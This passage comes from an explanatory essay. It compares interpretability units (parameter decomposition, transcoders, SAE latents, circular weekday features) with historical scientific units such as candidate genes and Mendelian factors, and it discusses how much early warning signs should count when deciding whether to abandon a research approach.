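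That comparison favored VPD, which was trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a general advantage. In one setup, transcoders raised the loss by 0.23 and VPD by 0.42.

But the transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained for. When transcoders trained only on the original model's activations received other transcoders' output instead, the loss rose by about 3. VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all conditions. This suggests that the transcoders had learned to fit a particular arrangement, while the subcomponents were closer to what the layers compute. VPD's advantage is therefore its stability when conditions change, not sparsity.

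All of these tests measure only how well a set of parts reproduces the output. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another but not what function connects them. They also say that a short list of weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation.

### Whether the list of components settles

The number of subcomponents in use was very stable, staying between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers allowed the method anywhere from half to four times the original number. The transcoders used nearly all the latents they were given, however many that was.

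The subcomponents themselves are less stable. The researchers ran the method with different seeds, matched each subcomponent to its closest counterpart and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.48 for the directions that subcomponents write and 0.52 for the directions they read, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents. Among transcoders trained in the usual way, those that imitate one layer at a time scored 0.81 and cross-layer ones scored 0.61. Both types scored below 0.45 when trained on the final output, so some of the instability may come from the training objective rather than the choice of unit.

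This also affects Bushnaq and colleagues' evidence that subcomponents do not split. Only 2.7 percent of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one close match in the largest, compared with 57 percent of the latents in a small transcoder. But if many subcomponents have no close match at all, that percentage would be low whether or not subcomponents split.

They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. That may be true, but a defender of SAEs could say the same about latents that change with the random seed. If instability is evidence that one unit doesn't pick out the network's own parts, the same must hold for the other unit.

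They also do not report decomposing a language model with random weights, so it is unknown whether the method would find easily described parts in an untrained model, as SAEs do.

### Tying weights to activation features

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) combines the two rival units. Its method, ASPD, trains an SAE and a set of weight components together, pairing each latent with one component that is active exactly when the latent is. The components have to reproduce the output of the weight matrix they come from, which gives a more direct training signal than the output of the whole model.

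They tested it on one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. To measure interpretability, they showed a judge model four passages that activated a component and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. To test editing, they removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how precisely this changed the feature. They compared this precision with that of removing random components, as a ratio, where 1 means no better than random.

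| Method | Odd one out, GPT-2 | Odd one out, Gemma-2-2B | Odd one out, Qwen-3-8B | Editing ratio, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder, treated as weight components | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were about as hard to interpret as random groups of passages, and its edits to single features were no better than random on any of the three models. This may be partly because VPD learns from the final output, which is a weak signal for one matrix deep in a large model. Adding ASPD's more direct signal improved interpretability somewhat.

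The editing test also favors ASPD. Cao and colleagues measured precision with the latents of a separate SAE, so a component scored well if it matched something an SAE would find. If SAEs find features of the activations rather than of the model, a component could be a real mechanism and still score badly. A neutral test would measure behavior, such as whether an edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone.

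ASPD may also have the problem that parameter decomposition was meant to avoid, because its components follow features that come partly from the activations. It leaves out the losses that VPD uses to make components removable in any combination, after those losses had mixed or harmful effects in tests. However, Cao and colleagues applied the method to all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2, and it recovered much of the well-known circuit for indirect objects. Removing one pair of components from the weights suppressed an attention pattern that the circuit depends on.

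### Days of the week on a circle

Another rival unit is a feature that is still found in the activations but can have more than one dimension. For example, the seven days of the week could sit about 51 degrees apart on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so we can't tell them apart using the first axis alone. On this circle, "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting day, whereas with seven separate latents we would need a rule for each day.

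Engels and colleagues found circles like this by grouping SAE latents that point in similar directions. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", they moved the activation in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 has the same circle but got only 8 of 49 such questions right, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

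The circle from the SAE latents also worked well in layer 6 of Mistral, where a circle the researchers had fitted to labeled days in layer 8 had almost no effect.

### Seven points or a continuous ring

Researchers have since reported other curved features, or *manifolds*, including helices for numbers. They often assume that every point on the curve means something. If the weekday circle represents time, for example, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should stand for something like midnight. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this when the phrase "very late on Monday" shifted the activation slightly toward Tuesday.

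Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this assumption in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. They found the same shifts, but the largest was about 6 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

They then used sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation halfway to the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time of day outside the circle.

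Uncertainty about the day did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved toward the center of the circle but stayed at the angle of one of the two days. When the researchers moved the activation around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and rapidly in between. Earlier work had found smooth changes, but only by intervening close to the output.

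These results favor seven separate states arranged in a circle. Naming one of seven days takes about 2.8 bits. Giving a position on the circle to the nearest hour of the week takes about 7.4 bits. The extra 4.6 bits would be wasted if the model doesn't use the points between days. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are already a discrete concept, so a concept like color might behave differently.

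Few other features like the circle have been found, either. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of latents in GPT-2 and found three clear circles, for days, months and years. They could not tell whether other such features are rare or their method misses them.

The order of the days is very unlikely to be an accident. Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest loop through the seven points visits the days in calendar order, which would happen only one time in 360 if the points were random. But they also cite work showing that correlations in the training data can produce circular arrangements, and other work in which a model represents a cycle as a circle without using the circle for its calculations. A circle can therefore be a feature of the activations in the critics' sense, and researchers who find one still need to test what the model does with it.

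## How early the signs appeared and when to act on them

A team that runs these checks will usually find some evidence against its unit but no proof, so it has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on. Earlier programs show how long researchers have taken to respond to warnings and that some warnings were mistaken.

| Unit | Adopted | Published warning | Informative test | Change in practice |
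|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelian factor, for traits like height | From 1900 | 1904 | 1918 | The unit survived |
| Cortical column | 1950s | 2005 or earlier | 2006, for ocular dominance columns | Only partial by 2026 |
| Candidate gene for depression | 1990s | 1994 | 2019 | From 2011, still incomplete in 2023 |
| Single artificial neuron | By the 2010s | 2020 or earlier | None that settled the question | About 2023, partly reversed in 2026 |
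| SAE latent | 2023 | 2024 | None that settled the question | One leading team changed course in 2025 |

Many of these dates are approximate. Barwich points out that scientists never disproved many of the ideas they now regard as failures, but gradually lost interest in them as other explanations took over.

Geneticists took 25 years to get from the first warning about candidate genes to the decisive test, while SAE researchers changed course about a year after the first warnings. The SAE researchers could move faster partly because they can train another SAE without recruiting patients. But quick changes can also be mistakes, as the return to neurons suggests.

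### Why candidate-gene research continued

By 1994 geneticists had warned in print that an association between a variant and a disease means very little on its own. One example was a search for genes that affect whether people in San Francisco can eat with chopsticks. An immune-system variant more common in people of Asian descent would appear to affect this ability, although it has nothing to do with dexterity.

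The critics suspected the same fault in a reported link between alcoholism and the gene DRD2, which later became one of the 18 candidate genes for depression. In the original study, 69 percent of 35 alcoholics had a certain variant, compared with 27 percent of 35 other people. The researchers had matched the two groups by race but not more closely by ancestry. By 1994, studies designed to avoid this problem had found no link.

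Terwilliger and Weiss (1998), in *Linkage disequilibrium mapping of complex disease*, pointed to growing evidence that different variants of the same gene can contribute to a disease, and urged geneticists to re-evaluate the prospects of their approach. *Replication validity of genetic association studies* (2001) combined 370 studies of 36 associations and found significant disagreement between studies of the same association. Hirschhorn, Lohmueller and colleagues (2002) found that only six of 166 associations studied at least three times had replicated consistently.

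However, well over half of the other 160 had appeared again at least once, which gave researchers a reason to continue. At the 5 percent level, a false association would need 14 further independent attempts to have an even chance of reappearing, and the associations in the 2001 analysis had only about ten studies each. Selective publication could explain the extra successes, but it was also reasonable to suspect some of the associations were real.

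The critics also disagreed about what to blame. In *Problems of reporting genetic associations with complex outcomes*, Colhoun, McKeigue and Davey Smith (2003) blamed publication bias, small samples and researchers' failure to attribute results to chance. They called these problems "all rectifiable", and feared that geneticists would either waste effort or reject a useful strategy. They were right about the faults, but anyone who accepted their explanation would fix the statistics and keep the same unit of analysis. Caspi and colleagues' finding about stress, published the same year, offered another way to keep it.

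Geneticists had no practical replacement either. *Twenty years of genome-wide association studies* dates the first GWAS to 2005 and credits a 2007 study by the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium with making the method popular.

After 2007 this excuse was weaker, but practice changed slowly and at different times in different fields. Hewitt (2011) tightened the rules of the journal *Behavior Genetics* in *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*, writing that many findings of the previous decade were probably "wrong or misleading". The journal would now usually require an adequately powered replication, a result that met genome-wide standards, or a meta-analysis. *Candidate and non-candidate genes in behavior genetics* (2012) observed that candidate genes still dominated brain-imaging research and the search for gene-by-environment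 interactions. Johnston, Lahey and Matthys (2013), in *Editorial Policy for Candidate Gene Studies*, reported that their child-psychology journal was receiving more candidate-gene papers, which they described as "exciting new directions".

By 2019 researchers had published about 450 studies of 5-HTTLPR, according to Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019). One meta-analysis had concluded that the variant affects how well antidepressants work, and a cost-effectiveness analysis had supported testing patients for it. The 2019 test did not examine responses to drugs, so it did not directly refute that conclusion, but doctors could have chosen treatments based on a variant with no effect.

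### Tests that could have come sooner

Researchers in the 1990s could not have assembled the 621,214 people of the 2019 test, but they did not need that many to test the effects they were reporting. In a study of 345 people, only an odds ratio of about 1.35 or more is significant. On the same assumptions, a study of about 700 people would detect an effect of that size 80 percent of the time, and a study of 2,000 would detect it more than 99 percent of the time. Even for an odds ratio of 1.2, about 1,900 people would give 80 percent power.

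Researchers also had enough participants for a much harder test, but had divided them among many small studies. If 450 studies had 345 people each, they would total about 155,000. Many studies used the same samples, but even a quarter of that total, about 39,000, would be enough to detect the odds ratio of 1.044 for the strongest variant in the large GWAS. In 2017, according to WashU Medicine, many of the teams that had studied 5-HTTLPR and stress ran the same analysis on data from more than 40,000 people and found no evidence that the gene changes the effect of stress on depression. They could probably have done this several years earlier, since the main obstacle was getting everyone to agree on one analysis.

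Three other checks needed no new technology:

- **Family comparisons.** A parent with two different variants of a gene passes on each one half of the time. If one of them contributes to a disease, children with the disease should have received it more than half of the time. Differences in ancestry cannot produce this result. Geneticists already had this test by 1994.
- **Unrelated variants.** Researchers could have measured arbitrary variants in the same people and checked whether the candidate did better. *Logistic regression protects against population structure in genetic association studies* (2005) compared several methods that use unrelated variants to guard against false positives from hidden differences in ancestry.
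- **The trend as samples grow.** Duncan, Ostacher and Ballon (2019), in *How genome-wide association studies (GWAS) made traditional candidate gene studies obsolete*, follow the strongest common variant for schizophrenia through three studies. Its p-value fell from 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ with about 7,000 people to 2.2 × 10⁻¹² with 52,000 and 3.5 × 10⁻³¹ with 150,000. The evidence for candidate genes became less clear as studies accumulated.

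Duncan and colleagues add that if any variant explained a large share of the risk of a psychiatric disorder, geneticists would have found it decades ago by tracking the stretches of chromosome that affected relatives share. Geneticists used this method to find the genes for Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis. It could rule out very large effects, but not the moderate ones that candidate-gene studies usually reported.

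Some tests did have to wait. Researchers needed whole-genome data to show that the 18 genes were no better than other genes, and very large samples to find the tiny effects that replaced them.

### When height seemed to refute Mendel

Acting on early warnings risks abandoning a sound unit of analysis. In 1904, for example, a leading statistician had what looked like good evidence against the unit that became the gene.

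Gregor Mendel studied seven traits that differ sharply between pea plants, such as whether the seeds are round or wrinkled. Mackay and Anholt (2022), in *Gregor Mendel’s legacy in quantitative genetics*, recount that he left out traits whose differences were "of a 'more or less' nature". The *biometricians*, led by Karl Pearson and W. F. R. Weldon, used statistics to study such traits, which include human height. They built on the work of Francis Galton, who had estimated how closely children resemble their parents. In an example from *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding*, if two parents are on average 9 cm taller than the population mean, their children will average about 6 cm above it.

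The Mendelians, led by William Bateson, thought that inheritance depends on discrete factors. *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics* describes a 1904 meeting where Bateson and Weldon argued so fiercely that the chair gave up and said, "Let them fight it out!"

Pearson had meanwhile tested Mendel's theory on height. He assumed that many factors add up and that each shows complete dominance, which means that one copy of the dominant variant has the same effect as two. Suppose a factor has two equally common variants, A and a, and that people with at least one A are tall. A quarter of people have two copies of a and are short. A short parent always passes on a, and the other parent does so half of the time, so half of a short parent's children are short. Since a quarter of all children are short, the share among the children of tall parents must be one sixth. For a trait with two values,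 the correlation between parent and child is the difference between these shares:

1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3

Adding up many such factors leaves the correlation at 1/3. Hill (2018), in *Contributions to quantitative genetic models by Yule and by Weinberg*, reports that Pearson found correlations of about 0.45 to 0.5 in real data and that he rejected Mendel's factors as the basis of traits like height.

The mistake was assuming complete dominance. If each copy of A adds the same amount, a parent passes on half of their deviation from the average, and the predicted correlation is 1/2. Udny Yule, a former student of Pearson's, showed this in 1906 in a note of just over two pages. Yule had already argued in 1902 that Mendel's laws led to a special case of the biometricians' law, according to *The History of the Panmictic Population Concept and Its Legacy*. Hill says geneticists have largely ignored Yule's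 contribution.

Mendel left out traits in which the hybrid was intermediate between its parents, so every trait he kept showed dominance. This probably made dominance look more general than it was.

A small example shows how discrete factors can produce a smooth range of heights. Suppose that each factor has two equally common variants, A and a, that a person with no A variants would be 160 cm tall, and that each A adds the same amount. A person has two copies of each factor, so three factors give six copies. To keep the range the same, each A adds 12 cm if there is one factor, 6 cm if there are two and 4 cm if there are three.

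| Factors | Possible heights (cm) | Share of people at each height |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160, 172, 184 | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| 2 | 160, 166, 172, 178, 184 | 6%, 25%, 38%, 25%, 6% |
| 3 | 160, 164, 168, 172, 176, 180, 184 | 2%, 9%, 23%, 31%, 23%, 9%, 2% |

With three factors the distribution already looks like a bell curve, and differences of a few centimeters from diet or health would fill the gaps between the seven heights. The example also solves a problem that had troubled Galton. If children's heights were the average of their parents' heights, the population would become more uniform in every generation. But two parents of 172 cm who each have one A and one a at all three factors can have children of all seven heights, in the same proportions as the whole population.

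In *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, Fisher (1918) worked out the general case, in which factors can differ in size, frequency and dominance. The paper could have appeared sooner. Discover reports that Fisher believed he had the solution by 1911 but did not write it up until 1916.

Fisher's theory also explained why siblings were more alike than parents and children, which Yule's had not. Dominance lowers the correlation between siblings only half as much as the correlation between parent and child, because siblings can inherit the same pair of variants. In the data Fisher used, the correlation for height was 0.543 between siblings and 0.507 between parent and child, a difference of only about two standard errors. The difference was larger for arm span and forearm length.

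This evidence was weaker than Fisher thought, since siblings also grow up together. The German physician Wilhelm Weinberg had pointed out in 1910 that relatives resemble each other partly because they share an environment, but few people read his work. Fisher was right about the unit, but he thought it very unlikely that causes other than inheritance explained even 5 percent of the variation in height. Family and twin studies now suggest about 20 percent.

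### How much a sign is worth

Candidate genes and Mendelian factors both failed an early test, so failing one does not by itself show that the unit is wrong. The value of such a failure as evidence depends on how much more often it occurs when the unit is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose a team begins with a 30 percent chance that its unit is wrong, a figure chosen only for illustration. Of 100 programs like this one, 30 have the wrong unit. If a sign appears in 60 percent of these and 30 percent of the other 70, it will appear in 18 programs with the wrong unit and 21 with the right one. The team should therefore raise its estimate to 46 percent (18/39) if it sees the sign and lower it to 20 percent (12/61) if it does not.

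The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the sign if the unit is wrong / chance if it is right)

Here the odds that the unit is wrong start at 3 to 7, and the sign doubles them to 6 to 7. A second independent sign of the same strength doubles them again to 12 to 7, a probability of 63 percent.

A failed replication can provide evidence of about this strength. If the true odds ratio is 1.35, a study of 345 people will miss the effect about half the time, while if there is no effect, it will find nothing 95 percent of the time. A failure is therefore 1.9 times as likely if the effect does not exist as if it does. But if the claimed odds ratio is only 1.044, the study will miss the effect about 94 percent of the time, so a failure is only 1.01 times as likely if the effect does not exist. Twenty such independent failures would raise the estimate only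 from 30 to 34 percent. The failed replications of the 1990s and 2000s were therefore good evidence against large effects but almost useless as evidence against tiny ones.

**Signs that share a cause should not count twice.** In an SAE, for example, merged latents and absorption can both come from too strong a demand for sparsity. If the second sign always appears with the first, it adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 46 percent. Often the overlap is partial. Among programs that show the first sign, the second might appear in 80 percent of those with a wrong unit and 60 percent of those with a right one. The estimate would then rise to 53 percent instead of 63.

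**Famous failures make signs look more reliable than they are.** Suppose a historian finds that nine of ten notorious failures had many unexplained exceptions early on, and guesses that only one in ten successful programs did. The sign would then seem nine times as likely when the unit is wrong, and someone who had put the chance of a wrong unit at 30 percent would raise it to 79 percent. But if 45 percent of successful programs also had such exceptions, the sign would be only twice as likely when the unit is wrong, and the estimate should rise only to 46 percent.

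Successful programs also have bad early signs. Pearson's correlations did not fit Mendel's factors, and the first lists of height variants left most of the variation in height unexplained. Hewitt acknowledged that some early failures to replicate were misleading because of poor methods or real differences between samples. Terwilliger and Weiss's doubts concerned the tendency of neighboring variants to be inherited together, which GWAS also depends on, yet GWAS succeeded with much larger samples.

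Once people know that a program failed, they can find warnings in its early papers that few readers noticed at the time, and they easily forget similar warnings about programs that did well. To measure how well a sign predicts failure, researchers should choose a set of programs without knowing how they ended, record which signs each showed in its first years, and only then look up the outcomes. Nobody appears to have done this for units of analysis, so any figure for a sign's predictive strength is still a guess.

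### Continue, repair, split effort or stop

Whether a team should abandon its unit of analysis depends on both the probability that the unit is wrong and how much the team would lose from each possible mistake. Suppose that continuing with a wrong unit would waste two years of work, and that abandoning a right one would set the team back three. At a 46 percent chance that the unit is wrong, the expected loss from continuing is 0.46 × 2, or about 0.9 years, and the expected loss from stopping is 0.54 × 3, or about 1.6 years, so the team should continue. At 63 percent, the team would lose an expected 1.3 years or so by continuing and 1.1 by stopping, so stopping is slightly better. The expected losses are equal at 60 percent.

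If a three-month experiment could settle the question, running it would be better than either choice at both probabilities, so a team should look for such an experiment before arguing about whether to stop.

Continuing a research program is reasonable when the same signs would be expected even if its unit of analysis were right. If geneticists had stopped in 2010 because their list of height variants was incomplete, they would not have produced a good map of those variants. Psychiatric researchers made the opposite mistake with 5-HTTLPR, continuing for hundreds of studies when they should have stopped.

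Repairing the program makes sense when someone can identify a particular fault and predict what will happen once it is removed. Yule's repair met this standard because dropping the assumption of complete dominance brought the predicted correlation close to the measured one, and Fisher's version then accounted for the difference between siblings and parents. But a team may keep making repairs. When Caspi and colleagues proposed that 5-HTTLPR matters only under stress, researchers could have agreed on a sample size and a result that would count against the idea. Without such an agreement, they were still testing it 16 years later.

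**Splitting effort** is best when the decisive test has to wait. In 2003, psychiatric geneticists could have continued some candidate-gene work while putting more money into large shared collections of DNA, which would have been useful whichever unit was right. Barwich mentions an argument that chemists should have kept the old phlogiston theory alongside the new chemistry of oxygen, because phlogiston theory pointed toward observations that later became part of electrochemistry. But splitting slows both lines of work, and a small team may not have enough people to finish either.

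**Stopping** is right when researchers have ruled out the effect they originally claimed and another unit works better. Duncan, who had published a candidate-gene study of depression in 2009, wrote ten years later that newer GWAS results should "entirely supersede" it. A team can also stop using a tool without rejecting the unit, as DeepMind's interpretability researchers largely did with SAEs. Stopping by mistake does less harm if the team keeps its data and methods. Cammarata could easily return to artificial neurons because every model still has them, but a laboratory that discards its blood samples may never be able to replace them.

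A field can split its effort more easily than one team can. Pearson's rejection of Mendel's factors did limited damage because the Mendelians ignored it, and Morgan's group was mapping fruit-fly genes before Fisher's paper appeared.
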